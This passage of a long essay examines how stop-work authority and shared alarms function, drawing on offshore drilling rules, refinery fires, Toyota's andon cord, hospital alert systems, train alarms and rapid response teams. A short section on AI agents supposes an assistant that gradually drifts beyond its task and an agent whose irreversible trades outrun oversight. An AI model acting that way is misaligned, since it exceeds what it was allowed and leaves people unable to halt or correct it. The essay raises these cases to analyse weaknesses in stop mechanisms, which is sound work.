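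The remaining clauses of this section of the rule cover restarting work and making sure that people know the procedure. Companies must include the procedure in every job safety analysis, the record of steps and hazards that a crew signs before starting a job. They must also teach it to new arrivals and review it at safety meetings. When BOEMRE costed the draft rule, it allowed only about 30 minutes of training per worker per year for stop-work authority, ultimate work authority and two other subjects combined.

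Section 250.1931 requires the company to identify the one person with ultimate work authority at each facility. BOEMRE's draft had allowed for "person(s)" with this authority, known to everyone by name. The final rule permits only one person at a time. It lets the company name a position instead of an individual, because commenters warned that crews rotate and a named individual may have flown home. The holder must be on site whenever a crew is working, even at a facility that is normally unmanned.

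Everyone on the facility must know who has ultimate work authority and who is in charge of each operation, including when either role changes hands. A company could meet part of this requirement by posting a notice. On the Deepwater Horizon, who was in charge changed in an emergency, so the notice would have had to include this, and somebody would still have had to decide that an emergency had begun.

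When several facilities are attached or work close together on one operation, the company must name one person with authority over all of them. This would cover a drilling rig standing over a fixed platform. It would be harder to apply to platforms like Claymore and Tartan, which shared pipelines with Piper Alpha but stood miles away from it. Tartan also belonged to another company.

Finally, if an emergency creates an imminent danger, the manager with this authority may take whatever action she judges most effective, without waiting for a call from shore. But the clause authorises her to act without obliging her to, so on its own it doesn't make her a holder. Another part of the regulations comes closer, by requiring an emergency plan that gives a qualified person "authority and responsibility" for starting the response.

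### Who lets the work resume

Under the offshore rule, work may resume when the person with ultimate work authority determines that the danger is over or never existed. She must record the decision in writing as soon as practicable, but work can restart before she does. By allowing for a danger that never existed, the rule treats a false alarm as a normal outcome and doesn't require anyone to prove that the painter was right.

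One commenter argued that the immediate supervisor of the task would often be a better person to restart it, because the supervisor knows the job and is already there. BSEE disagreed because the person with ultimate work authority is responsible for safety and operations across the whole facility. Another reason to keep the decision away from the supervisor is that he may be behind schedule and want to resume the job. If he could restart it a minute after a worker stopped it, workers would soon learn that stopping a job annoys him and achieves nothing.

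However, moving the decision up can make each stop longer. If the supervisor could have cleared the lift in 10 minutes but the crew must wait an hour for the installation manager, each stop loses six times as much working time, and the painter knows that everyone will be waiting because of him. In the volunteer's dilemma, this raises *c*, the cost of acting, and so makes people less likely to act. A company can reduce the delay by making the installation manager a named responder as well, so that she answers quickly.

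The rule also lets one person undo anyone's stop. Nobody may ignore the painter's call, but the holder can decide that there was no danger and send the crew straight back to work. Workers' protection therefore depends heavily on how free the holder is from production pressure. BOEMRE considered requiring the oil company's representative, the "company man", to be on site at all times and hold the authority, but rejected the idea because it would be expensive and would interfere with contracts between oil companies and their contractors. Companies can still choose a holder whose bonus depends on output.

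### Chevron Richmond, 2012

On 6 August 2012, a pipe carrying light gas oil began to leak at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. The unit kept running while contractors put up scaffolding beneath the leak and firefighters tried to strip away the pipe's insulation, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2015). The firefighters put out a small fire, but the pipe then ruptured and a cloud of vapour surrounded the crew. Some of them escaped on their hands and knees before the vapour ignited. The Board's *CSB Board Approves Chevron Refinery Final Report with a Unanimous Vote* (2015) reports that the fire endangered 19 workers and led more than 15,000 residents to seek medical attention.

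Unlike the riders who walked past the trapped man at Davis station, many people responded to the leak and worked hard, but they worked on finding and repairing it while the unit ran. The Board found that their efforts made the leak worse. The tip of a firefighter's pole matched an apparent puncture in the failed pipe. A repair in progress can hide the fact that nobody has decided to stop, because everyone can see that somebody is dealing with the problem.

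Poor information contributed to the failure. Staff miscommunicated about the properties of the material in the pipe and did not know how badly corrosion had thinned the metal. But in the years before the fire, others at Chevron had tried to get the company to inspect every component of this piping or replace it with a more resistant steel.

Management's attitude to stopping mattered too. *Chevron Management Failures Led to Massive August 2012 Explosion in Richmond*, an article in the local newspaper East Bay Express, reports that Chevron had no protocol for responding to leaks. Without one, nothing forced anyone to choose between running and shutting down. The article also quotes the Board's criticism of a safety culture that "encourages continued operation of a unit despite hazardous leaks".

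Workers at the refinery formally had stop-work authority, but Chevron's 2008 and 2010 safety culture surveys of operators, mechanics, managers and engineers found that workers were reluctant to use it, the East Bay Express reports. The surveys measured attitudes, which may not predict what workers do when a pipe is leaking. But Chevron had evidence of this reluctance at least two years before the fire, so the weakness of its policy should not have been a surprise.

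### Why California separates recommending from ordering

After the fire, California adopted a rule for petroleum refineries that took effect in October 2017. According to Perez, the rule divides the power to shut down a process. It differs from the offshore rule in what each person may do and what hazard justifies the action.

| | US offshore rule | California refinery rule |
|---|---|---|
| Any worker | May stop a job directly | May recommend a shutdown |
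| One identified person | Decides when work resumes and has the final say in an emergency | The qualified operator in charge of the unit may order a partial or complete shutdown |
| Hazard | Imminent danger to people or the environment | A "process safety hazard" |

Physics partly explains the difference. Perez points out that a refinery holds material under pressure, at high temperature or in the middle of a reaction, and that closing the wrong valve can cause the release the shutdown was meant to prevent. Operators must therefore shut the plant down in a set order. Pausing a crane with its load clear of people is usually much simpler.

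The threshold from the sepsis example, *W*/(*W* + *L*), also applies here. If carrying on with the crane lift when the danger is real does 100 times as much harm as a needless stop, the painter should stop the lift when he thinks there is at least a 1% chance of an accident. If an unnecessary shutdown of a refinery unit does a quarter as much harm as a missed leak, the threshold is 20%. Most workers can recognise a 1% chance that a load will fall on someone. Judging whether the chance of a leak has passed 20% takes knowledge of the process, and so does shutting the unit down without making things worse.

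California's arrangement gives the final decision to an operator who has this knowledge. It also improves on the federal rules for onshore plants. Perez notes that those rules assign emergency shutdown to "qualified operators" and give a worker who sees a hazard only the right to refuse work that he reasonably believes would cause death or serious injury. Refusing protects the worker but does not shut down the unit.

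A right to recommend still has weaknesses. A worker may assume that someone closer to the leak has already recommended a shutdown, so diffusion of responsibility can return. The operator may also be junior to managers at the scene who would rather keep the unit running. The rule lets her order a shutdown anyway, but she still has to work for them afterward. Offshore, the person with ultimate work authority usually ranks higher but may know less about a particular piece of equipment.

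But California's trigger is broader in one useful respect, because a process safety hazard need not be imminent. A worker could recommend shutting down a unit because its pipes had become too thin, well before any leaked.

Neither arrangement helps if the operator doesn't recognise the hazard. At DuPont's chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, control room alarms signalled high pressure in the equipment. Operators blamed a long-standing problem with condensate, which was mostly water. The cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers. In Perez's account, nobody in the control room was waiting for permission or for a colleague to act. The operators had misread the alarms, so clearer authority to stop work would have helped little.

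### How often workers use the authority

BOEMRE appears to have expected little use of stop-work authority when it estimated the cost of its draft offshore rule. For the paperwork estimate, it assumed that companies would document a decision to resume work once every two weeks, or 26 times a year across all US offshore operations. About 63,000 people worked there, on 3,454 facilities, of which 1,007 were manned. Even if all 26 stops happened on manned facilities, each manned facility would document a restart only about once every 39 years on average.

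This was a budgeting assumption, and BOEMRE hadn't counted actual stops. It allowed eight hours of paperwork per decision, which suggests it had only serious stoppages in mind. If a worker calls out, waits for a colleague to move and then carries on, the stop may never be recorded. BOEMRE also admitted it had no way to estimate how often false alarms would stop work, and asked the public for help. A company that wants to know whether its workers use the authority has to count small stops too, including any that turn out to be unnecessary.

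Three of the accident investigations that BOEMRE reviewed for 2010 identified a failure to use stop-work authority as a key contributing cause. One person died in those incidents and two were seriously injured. Hazard analysis came up 18 times and the mechanical condition of equipment 15 times. Investigators look only at jobs that went wrong, so this record leaves out every job that somebody stopped in time. They also know the outcome, which makes the moment to stop look more obvious than it was to the people there.

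Fear of reprisal is the most common reason in these sources for not stopping work. Commenters on the draft rule said this fear had made workers hesitate before past offshore accidents, and argued that stop-work programmes should therefore stay voluntary. BSEE drew the opposite conclusion and made them mandatory. The commenters had a point, because forbidding a company to punish workers doesn't make them feel safe. A contractor may suspect that the company won't ask for him on the next job, and it would be very hard for him to prove that this was a punishment.

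Fear and diffusion of responsibility both keep people silent, but they call for different remedies. A frightened worker may know he should speak up and may do so if he can stay anonymous. US offshore workers can report hazards anonymously to BSEE, although a hotline can't stop a lift that is already under way. A worker who feels less responsible because others are present needs anonymity less than he needs someone to give him responsibility for speaking up. If diffusion is the main cause, people working alone or in pairs should stop similar jobs more readily than members of large crews. If fear is the main cause, stops should become more common under supervisors who have thanked people for earlier false alarms, whatever the size of the crew.

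Companies could test this with their own records if they recorded who was present at each stop and how many jobs each crew did. One commenter asked BSEE to require an independent, anonymous survey of safety culture at least every three years, partly to learn whether workers felt able to stop work. BSEE saw value in the idea but left it for possible future rules.

### Whether the two-level rule reduced accidents

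Before the rule took effect, the government could not put a figure on its benefits. BOEMRE listed them as "undetermined" in 2011, and BSEE repeated in 2013 that the lives saved and risks avoided were difficult to quantify. It estimated that the rule would cost the industry about $17 million a year, and cited a 1987 underground blowout that tilted a platform in the Gulf of Mexico and cost $274 million. At those prices, the rule would pay for itself by preventing one such accident every 16 years. This is a break-even calculation, and is not evidence that the rule has prevented accidents at that rate.

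Comparing accident rates before and after 2014 would not settle the matter either. The same rule introduced new job safety analyses, training and outside audits, so a fall in accidents could be due to any of them. Oil prices also roughly halved in the second half of 2014, which affected how much companies drilled. BOEMRE warned that changes in offshore safety figures may have many causes.

Most companies already had stop-work authority, so making it compulsory may have changed little on their rigs, but ultimate work authority was new to most operators, according to BOEMRE. A useful study would therefore compare companies that had to give one person ultimate work authority with companies that already had such a person, doing similar work over the same years. It would need to measure how long dangerous jobs ran before somebody stopped them as well as how many people got hurt, because serious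 accidents are too rare for most companies to learn much from their own totals.

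## When a stop that anyone can trigger works

Workers at a Toyota car plant in Kentucky pull a cord thousands of times a week, and each pull will stop the production line unless somebody solves the worker's problem first. This seems to contradict the saying that a power given to everyone goes unused. The cord is called an andon, after the Japanese word for lantern, because pulling it lights a lamp.

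### Toyota's andon cord

Suppose a worker fitting a car door finds that a bolt won't tighten. He pulls the cord at his station, which lights the station's number on a signboard and calls the team leader. The line keeps moving towards a fixed position, where each station completes one job. If the leader solves the problem before the line gets there, she pulls the cord again and the line never stops. Otherwise it stops there. Liker and Meier, whose handbook Lean Blog (2026) summarises, put the time between the pull and the stop at roughly 5 to 30 seconds.

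The delay gives the supervisor time to deal with the problem and keeps the stations in step if the line does stop, according to a 1992 Toyota booklet described in Lean Blog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026). Sensors on machines can also light the board, as the Lean Enterprise Institute notes, so the same person responds whether a worker or a machine detects the fault.

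If nobody answers the worker's call, the line stops, so he doesn't have to persuade anyone that the bolt matters. The sepsis alert, by contrast, keeps paging by default until one of the 20 staff acts.

Toyota has to staff this arrangement. The team leader's job is to be available, and between calls she looks into the causes of earlier ones, according to Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota's First Andon Cord?* (2026). Lean Blog's *Andon Cords at the Toyota Takaota Plant* (2012) describes a visit to a plant in Japan that had one leader for every eight workers. Workers there pulled the cords almost constantly, but the visitor saw the line stop only once.

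Estimates of how often workers pull the cord vary widely. Workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled it 2,000 times a week, according to a BBC report quoted by Lean Blog (2007). Gemba Academy, citing Toyota's virtual tour, gives 5,000 pulls a day for Toyota's Kentucky operation, which is more than 12 times as many over a five-day week. The two figures may come from different years or count different things, and both are second-hand.

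Even the lower figure is about a thousand times the one for Ford, where workers pulled the cord about twice a week, according to Lean Blog's *What Is an Andon Cord?* (2012). Better parts could hardly explain so large a difference. Mark Graban, who writes the blog, blames Ford's management, which had adopted Toyota's designs and paperwork without letting workers pull the cord to fix quality problems. In the Shingo Institute's *Psychological Safety*, he argues that people speak up when they don't fear punishment and when speaking up gets problems solved. This is plausible, but one comparison between companies can't show which of these conditions Ford lacked.

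The cord is also a weaker counterexample than it seems. Everyone on the line has one, but each worker watches a different station. A worker who notices a loose bolt is probably the only person who knows about it, so diffusion of responsibility hardly arises.

When several workers do see the same defect, it helps that each loses little by pulling the cord. In the volunteer's dilemma, reducing what a person loses by acting from a fifth of the benefit to a hundredth lowers the chance that none of 20 people acts from 18.4% to about 0.8%.

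### Virginia Mason's Patient Safety Alert

In 2002, executives from Virginia Mason, a medical centre in Seattle, visited Toyota in Japan, where any worker can stop the production line, and decided to build a similar system for patients. A survey that year had found that most staff expected to be punished or dismissed if they reported their own mistakes, according to Virginia Mason Institute's *Safety Crusade*, a book chapter on the programme. Executives also feared that errors were so common that the hospital's work, once stopped, would never restart.

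The Patient Safety Alert began that autumn. *Alert system helps stop error before it harms* (2009) describes how staff must report and stop anything that endangers a patient. The chief executive, Gary Kaplan, insisted that an executive answer each alert, and asked his senior colleagues to drop what they were doing when one came in. An executive could dismiss an alert as unjustified only if Cathie Furman, the senior vice president for quality, agreed. If she was unsure, Kaplan decided. Under the US offshore rule, by contrast, one person can send the crew back to work.

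Staff were still reluctant at first. Some had reported problems before and seen nothing happen, and others thought their colleagues would shun them. Nurses feared doctors' anger. The chapter describes a nurse who noticed that a cancer patient had not had two tests the protocol required before chemotherapy. The doctor told her to start anyway. The nurse phoned the chief of cancer services, who backed her, and the doctor then phoned the nurse and berated her. When the nurse reported this too, the chief called an alert and the hospital took the doctor off duty while it investigated.

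News of the incident spread quickly, and executives thanked the nurse in person. Virginia Mason Institute's later *Patient Safety Survey Participation Sharply Increases* appears to describe the same incident, but in it the nurse calls the alerts herself. The difference matters because in the first version she relied on a senior doctor she could telephone, and the alert came only afterwards.

The alert system did not prevent the death of Mary McClinton in November 2004. A technician preparing for a procedure on her blood vessels had three unlabelled bowls of clear liquid, and filled a syringe with antiseptic instead of dye. Some people who had come into the room earlier had wondered whether the set-up was safe, but they didn't say so. The radiologist called an alert when McClinton woke in severe pain, but the antiseptic was already in her blood. Staff had had the power to stop unsafe work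 for two years, and a senior person was ready to answer them, but they still had to be sure enough of the danger to speak.

The hospital made that judgement easier three months later. Until then, an event had to be "significant" to count as an alert, and staff and executives lost time arguing over whether it was. From February 2005, anything that affected a patient's safety or well-being counted. Staff sorted alerts by colour. About 1% were red, the most serious, 8% were orange, and the rest were yellow, which could include an out-of-date tuna sandwich. Since 2007, a red alert has stayed open until the hospital's board is satisfied with the remedy.

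By about 2010, staff had called more than 15,000 alerts. The total reached 50,000 in September 2014. By the end of that year, staff were averaging 879 alerts, apparently per month, against a goal of 1,000. The wider definition accounts for some of this growth. If 1% of alerts were still red in 2014, about nine a month were red. Most of the others were reports of small problems, so the totals are better evidence that staff speak up than that they stop treatment.

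Virginia Mason's institute also reports a 74% reduction in the hospital's liability claims over the ten years to May 2015. The institute promotes the hospital's methods and offers no comparison with similar hospitals. The hospital had also begun apologising to patients promptly and covering the extra costs of harm, which could reduce claims by itself. In the hospital's 2013 survey, more than ten years after the programme began, a fifth of answers did not agree that staff speak up freely.

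### Danger signals and passenger alarms

In 1898, many of the staff on London's Metropolitan Railway could stop a train. Perez found that the railway's rules required engine-drivers, guards, gatekeepers and fog-signalmen to carry detonators, small charges that clip to the rail and explode under a passing wheel. A driver who ran over one had to stop and then proceed cautiously. He had no discretion, so a gatekeeper could stop him without outranking him or explaining why. If no further signal followed, the driver had to treat the silence as a danger signal, so the default was caution when information was missing, as on Toyota's line.

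The rules also required the rear guard of a train stopped on the line to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, unless he reached a signal box first, and lay detonators along the way to warn the next train. A railway could therefore let many people signal danger while making one person responsible for doing so. However, the rule book doesn't show how reliably staff followed these rules.

Passengers have had a more limited power. On the London Underground's Central line, their alarm applies the brakes only if part of the train is at a platform. Otherwise, the train continues to the next station, where staff can deal with an emergency more easily. *Uncontrolled evacuation of a London Underground train at Holland Park station* (2014), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), examines a failure of this arrangement.

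On 25 August 2013, a crowded train was leaving Holland Park when smoke from a faulty motor entered the carriages. A passenger pulled the alarm, and the train stopped after about five metres with its front carriage partly in the tunnel. The driver asked over the intercom what was wrong. Passengers shouted that there was a fire, but he thought they said "fight". He called the control room and then went to investigate, leaving his radio behind.

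Passengers set off seven alarms in almost three minutes. The driver had been trained to handle only one alarm at a time, and he thought the first was sounding again. Controllers could see on camera that people were climbing out, and they tried repeatedly to reach him. Most passengers heard nothing from him, and they saw no staff on the platform for about two and a half minutes. About 13 people, including children, climbed over the barriers between carriages to reach the platform. RAIB says they might have fallen onto the track, whereas Perez writes that they climbed out onto it. The driver opened the doors just under four minutes after the train stopped. Nobody reported an injury, and there was virtually no danger from fire.

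A named person was responsible for responding to the alarm, and he began almost at once. But he misunderstood the problem, and passengers couldn't see that he was dealing with it. The stop had also made his job harder. If the whole train had still been at the platform, the rules would have required him to open the doors before investigating. But one carriage was partly in the tunnel, where passengers could have stepped out beside a live rail, so he had to investigate first.

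It would have been better to stop the train earlier, at Holland Park. Staff at the previous station had reported a burning smell, and controllers then had 73 seconds to hold the train there. The controllers were changing shifts, and RAIB couldn't establish why nobody called the driver.

Responders' training can lapse even while the alarm still works. In 2023, passengers again let themselves out of a train that was only partly in the platform, this time at Clapham Common. Railway Gazette quotes RAIB's chief inspector as saying that London Underground had used Holland Park as a training example for years but had since dropped it. RAIB's *Uncontrolled evacuation of a partially platformed train at Clapham Common* (2024) lists the failure to retain those lessons as a possible underlying factor.

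### The cost of needless stops

Passengers set off alarms on British trains more than 8,500 times in the year to August 2019, causing over 174,000 minutes of delay, according to BBC News' *Train emergency alarm delays rise as more passengers call for help*. That is about 20 minutes per alarm, including genuine emergencies. Needless alarms caused similar delays at one operator, Greater Anglia, which had 219 of them in 2018. They caused around 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each, the Gazette (2019) reported.

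A stop that anyone can trigger can be worth having even when most uses are needless. In the Indian state of Kerala, railway officials judged 594 of this year's 1,064 alarm-chain pulls frivolous, according to The New Indian Express' *Sidetracked* (2026). The chain is still worth having if the other 470 pulls each prevented, on average, more than about 1.3 times the harm that a needless pull causes. Some of them were for medical emergencies or accidents, so the average is probably well above that. This assumes that officials judged the cases correctly and that passengers had no quicker way to get help.

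Railways try to deter misuse with penalties. Police or railway staff arrested 5,180 people for misusing the alarm chain in the Delhi division in 2025, and offenders can face up to a year in prison, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 5,100 people held for misuse of alarm chain in Delhi Divison* (2026). Toyota can do without such penalties partly because a worker gains little from a needless pull. A passenger who has slept past his station gains a great deal from stopping the train, but he delays everyone else.

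But a penalty can also deter someone who smells smoke and isn't sure what it is. Kerala's officials don't register a case in most genuine emergencies, but this reassures only passengers who know about it and expect officials to believe them. It is sensible to punish deliberate misuse and excuse honest mistakes, though the difference may not be obvious to a passenger in the carriage.

Toyota mostly avoids the problem by keeping the delay from each pull short. If every pull in Georgetown held up the line for 19 minutes, as a needless alarm does on Greater Anglia, a week's 2,000 pulls would cause 633 hours of delay, far more than the 168 hours in a week.

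### What AI systems in use often lack

These cases suggest that giving many people the power to stop a system works best when stopping causes little disruption and can be reversed, those people can see the problem that calls for a stop, a named responder answers within a fixed time, and no one is punished for an honest false alarm. Toyota's cord meets all these conditions, while the invented hospital's sepsis alert meets almost none.

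| Condition | Toyota's cord | Holland Park alarm | Sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap, reversible stop | The line usually keeps moving | The train stopped partly in a tunnel with its doors locked | Suspension removes early warnings from every ward |
| Visible trigger | A fault at the worker's own station | Smoke that passengers noticed but the driver did not | A pattern that shows only across wards |
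| Named responder | A team leader who stays available | A driver with no training for several alarms | Nobody |
| Fixed response time | Roughly 5 to 30 seconds, then the line stops | Doors opened after nearly four minutes | None |
| No penalty for an honest false alarm | Pulling is part of the job | The law punishes use without reasonable cause | The policy gives no assurance |

The cases are too few to show which condition matters most. Virginia Mason named its responders but did not make every danger easy to recognise, and McClinton's death shows the harm that can result. A response time is easier to add. PeaceHealth, another hospital group, requires a nursing supervisor to answer a "Safety STOP" within 10 minutes and a trained responder to reach the site within 90 minutes.

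AI agents, which take actions as well as produce text, can fail several of the conditions for a working stop at once. Perez imagines one that sells a customer's investments faster than the customer can read the confirmations, and stopping it doesn't reverse the sales. In another scenario, an assistant gradually drifts beyond its task, but each step seems too reasonable to justify stopping it. The developer, the deployer and the company running the servers may each be able to halt only part of such a system, so the person raising the alarm may not know whom to call. These scenarios are hypothetical, so they identify weaknesses but don't measure how common they are.

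Simpler AI tools can be much closer to the Toyota case. If a program drafts letters for a clerk, she can tell when a draft is bad, and pausing the program means a few minutes of typing for her. Her employer could let any clerk pause it and name a supervisor to respond when one does.

Toyota's default could be dangerous for the sepsis alert. If an unanswered complaint suspended the alert after 10 minutes, one mistaken nurse could leave every ward without early warnings. One safer default would be to mark the pages as doubtful while a named person checks the lactate values, and to tell staff to examine each patient before acting on a page.

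## Hospitals: unclear ownership, rank and the late call for help

A previously healthy 32-year-old man fell acutely ill and was treated in intensive care at Yale-New Haven Hospital for a rash and failing kidneys and lungs. At one point, more than 40 doctors were involved in his care. Stavert and Lott were trainee dermatologists on a team that came to examine the rash. In *The Bystander Effect in Medical Care* (2013), they use his case to argue that when many doctors share a patient, each may assume that someone else is responsible.

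Over 11 days, nine specialist teams saw the patient, and he had more than 25 laboratory tests and two scans a day, many of them unnecessary, according to East Idaho News' *Too Many Doctors Can Hurt a Patient in 'Bystander Effect'*. Dermatologists discussed his rash in one room, intensive care doctors debated his ventilator settings in a hallway, and a third team puzzled over his failing organs at a distant desk. According to the two trainees, nobody acted decisively until he suddenly got worse and whichever doctor was there had to. He recovered, Dodson (2013) reports in *The 'bystander effect' in crime also applies to medicine*.

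One case can't show that the number of doctors caused the delay. The disease was hard to diagnose, so a single doctor might have hesitated just as long and ordered just as many tests. Stavert and Lott offer the case as an illustration, and they had no similar patient with one doctor in charge for comparison.

Dodson quotes Stavert as saying that people may be more likely to act when they are friends, so hospitals should encourage specialties to work together and perhaps pay them for doing so. That might help 40 doctors reach a decision, but the proposed remedies don't include putting one doctor in charge, so a nurse who needs help at night still wouldn't know which doctor to phone.

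Specialists can also defer to one another in a circle. In an essay by Rosenbaum that Smith (2019) summarises in *NEJM Brilliance*, a patient's medical team waited for the gastroenterologists, who waited for the radiologists, who referred the question back to the medical team. This ended when a new gastroenterologist came on duty, saw how distressed the patient and her family were, and decided that the case was hers. She collected the scans from another hospital and sat in the radiology department for a couple of hours until the radiologist had time to talk. No one had asked her to do this. Her colleagues had the same right to do it, but it would have taken each of them an afternoon.

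### Rapid response teams

A rapid response team, or medical emergency team, is a small group of critical care staff who come to an ordinary ward when a patient deteriorates. The team is usually available day and night, according to *We Don’t Want to Cry Wolf*, an interview study of nurses who call such teams. The hospital decides in advance which signs justify a call, such as an abnormal pulse or breathing rate. Any nurse or doctor who sees one of these signs may phone the team directly.

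The arrangement is much like Toyota's cord. The hospital has written down what should trigger a call, a known group is responsible for answering, and a needless call can do little harm beyond taking up the team's time. A nurse can also call for help when a doctor thinks she is worrying about nothing. A shared power should work here if it works anywhere in a hospital.

The first randomised trial of these teams, MERIT, took place in 23 Australian hospitals. *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (MERIT study investigators, 2005) reports that 12 hospitals were assigned to introduce a team and 11 to carry on as usual. After two months of baseline measurements, the 12 hospitals spent four months teaching staff when and how to call. Staff identity badges and posters listed the criteria for calling, according to *Demonstrating the benefit of medical emergency teams (MET) proves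 more difficult* (Chrysochoou and Gunn, 2006). The investigators then compared the two groups over six months.

| Events per 1,000 admissions | Hospitals without the new team | Hospitals with the new team |
|---|---|---|
| Calls for an emergency team | 3.1 | 8.7 |
| Cardiac arrest, unexpected death or unplanned intensive care (main outcome) | 5.86 | 5.31 |
| Cardiac arrests | 1.64 | 1.31 |
| Unplanned admissions to intensive care | 4.68 | 4.19 |
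| Unexpected deaths | 1.18 | 1.06 |

Staff who had a new team to call made nearly three times as many emergency calls as staff who didn't. Their patients did slightly better on every measure, but the differences were well within what chance could produce. If the teams had no effect, a gap at least as large as the one in the main outcome would occur about 64% of the time.

Chrysochoou and Gunn think the trial was probably too small. The investigators had calculated that 18 hospitals would give them a 90% chance of detecting a 30% reduction in the main outcome. But serious events were rarer than they had expected, and hospitals differed more from one another, so they later estimated that they would have needed more than 100 hospitals. They observed a reduction of about 9%, which a trial of this size was unlikely to distinguish from zero.

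Low use is another possible explanation. Staff called the team for only 30% of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care. Chrysochoou and Gunn treat this as the share of all cases that met the criteria, but it excludes patients who recovered on the ward. *Evaluating processes of care and outcomes of children in hospital (EPOCH)* notes that nobody knows how many such patients there were. The true share could therefore be higher or lower.

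The other 70% may still have received help. According to the same critique, staff in both groups of hospitals referred about 90% of patients who met the criteria to intensive care doctors. Many nurses and doctors evidently got help by the route they already knew. The critique also notes that fewer than half of the patients who urgently needed intensive care had met the criteria. If staff called the team for 30% of those, the criteria led to a team call for fewer than 15% of the patients who most needed one.

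MERIT is therefore evidence against the idea that a power given to everyone goes unused, because calls rose sharply once staff had the power and some training. It provides much less evidence about why staff didn't call more. A nurse may not have measured the patient's breathing, or may have asked the patient's own doctor first. She may also have assumed that a colleague had already phoned, which would be diffusion of responsibility, but the trial didn't record what she was thinking.

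Staff at other hospitals have called the team much more often. *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* describes a hospital where staff called it 48.7 times per 1,000 patients, 5.6 times the MERIT rate, after 12 months of preparation rather than MERIT's four. Long-term mortality after surgery also fell there. The comparison overstates the effect of the longer preparation, because these patients had all had major operations and were more likely to need a team than the average patient admitted to hospital.

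Preparing staff for a medical emergency team may itself reduce cardiac arrests. In *Long term effect of a medical emergency team on cardiac arrests*, arrests at a teaching hospital fell from 4.06 to 2.45 per 1,000 admissions while staff were still learning about the new system, before there was a team to call. Nurses may have started acting on the danger signs as soon as they learned them. Care may also have been improving for unrelated reasons, as it seems to have done in MERIT, where cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths fell from baseline across the two groups combined.

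*Medical emergency teams are associated with reduced mortality* has the largest set of figures, covering 5.9 million admissions to 12 hospitals over ten years. There were 3.92 deaths per 1,000 patient days when a hospital had a team and 4.56 when it didn't. The rate was still 12% lower with a team after adjusting for the year. This is more encouraging than MERIT, but the same problem applies, because hospitals weren't randomly assigned to get a team early, and those that did may have been better in other ways too.

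### Late calls and automatic ones

A rapid response team that staff call three hours late may not be much better than no team. *Diurnal variation in the performance of rapid response systems* distinguishes calls that staff never make from calls they make late, and traces both to the three stages of detecting an abnormal sign, recording it and acting on it. Nurses' seniority and experience may affect how often they act on one.

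*Failure to activate the in-hospital emergency team* (Barbosa, Gomes and colleagues, 2016) examined 285 calls at one Portuguese hospital and found that staff had called late in 22.1% of them, or about 63. The true failure rate was probably higher, because a study of calls can't include patients for whom nobody called.

Some of the delay begins before anyone considers who should call for help. *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems* (Difonzo, 2019) reviewed 31 studies and found that missing records of vital signs made it harder to recognise patients in trouble. Other delays come from reluctance to call. The phrase "cry wolf" in the title of the nurses' interview study suggests a fear of calling unnecessarily, similar to the fear of embarrassment in the bystander experiments. That study also cites research linking late calls to longer hospital stays and more deaths. However,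 patients whose illness is hard to recognise may both wait longer and die more often, so the delay may not have caused all of the extra deaths.

A hospital can automate the call so that staff don't have to decide whether to make it. At Samsung Medical Center in Seoul, software has called the team since August 2016, according to *Deep Learning-Based Early Warning Score for Predicting Clinical Deterioration*. Whenever a nurse enters a patient's vital signs, the software calculates a warning score, which determines whether it calls the team. The hospital expects the team to arrive within 10 minutes. Doctors and nurses can still phone the team themselves.

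How much an automatic call helps depends on which stage was failing. Suppose that staff measure the right signs in time for 90% of deteriorating patients, record them promptly for 90% of those, and then phone the team for half of the rest. About 40% of patients get a timely call, and automating the call would raise this to 81%. Now suppose that staff measure the signs in time for only half of the patients, but record them promptly for 90% of those and phone for 90% of the patients recorded. About 40% again get a timely call, but automation raises this only to 45%, because the software can't act on signs that nobody measured.

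Automatic calling also protects the nurse from looking foolish, since she didn't choose to call, but it may well bring the team to more patients who don't need it. Na, Ko and colleagues (2021) compared automatic with telephoned calls in *Automated alert and activation of medical emergency team using early warning score*, and noted that there were few data on whether automation shortens the delay or improves patients' outcomes. Researchers need to measure both the delay and the outcomes, because MERIT produced many more calls without a clear benefit to patients.

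Somebody must also be free to come. *Development, implementation, and evaluation of a rapid response system* reports that staff at a Nigerian teaching hospital called its four-member response team 95 times in seven months. No member came to 11 of those calls, and no more than three came to any of the others. The first member took an average of 13 minutes to arrive. Those who missed calls said they had been busy with other clinical work. The hospital had named its responders but, unlike Toyota, had not freed them from their other duties.

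### When the senior person is wrong

Rank can keep people quiet even when they are sure of the danger and know that nobody else will mention it. In *Power and conflict* (2015), Friedman and colleagues put 34 trainees through a simulated airway emergency alongside a consultant anaesthetist, a fully qualified specialist, who was secretly following the researchers' script. The consultant made clearly wrong decisions, and each trainee had four opportunities to object. The consultant was strict with some trainees, chosen at random, and shut them out of the discussion, but was open with the rest and included them.

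The researchers scored how effectively each trainee challenged the consultant. The median best score was 3.0 with the strict consultant and 3.5 with the open one, a difference that would arise by chance about 6% of the time. They concluded that the consultant's manner had no significant effect. But with only 34 trainees, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, and the difference was in the expected direction.

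Trainees generally failed to challenge the consultant effectively, which suggests that having a pleasant senior colleague doesn't solve the problem. But all the participants were junior to the consultant, and no comparison group faced the same errors from another trainee, so we can't tell how much of the failure was due to rank rather than inexperience or surprise.

The best-known real case is the death of Elaine Bromiley, a 37-year-old who went to a private clinic in England for routine sinus surgery on 29 March 2005. *Accidents will happen* (Campbell, 2016) reports that she had her anaesthetic at 8.35 a.m. and that the anaesthetist then couldn't get air into her lungs. Within four minutes her blood oxygen had fallen to 40%, compared with above 95% in a healthy person. A second consultant anaesthetist and a surgeon came to help, and the three kept trying to pass a tube down her throat. They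 inserted an airway device at 9 a.m., but by then she had severe brain damage, and she died 13 days later.

Guidelines for this emergency tell doctors to stop trying to insert the tube and get oxygen to the patient another way, if necessary through a cut in the windpipe. Harmer (2005), in *Independent Review on the Care Given to Mrs Elaine Bromiley*, found that the consultants had not followed them and "appeared to become oblivious to the passing of time". He thought a team with their skills could very easily have opened the windpipe. The theatre staff had the equipment ready, and when he interviewed them they all seemed surprised that the consultants hadn't used it. He wrote that nobody could be certain Mrs Bromiley would have lived if they had.

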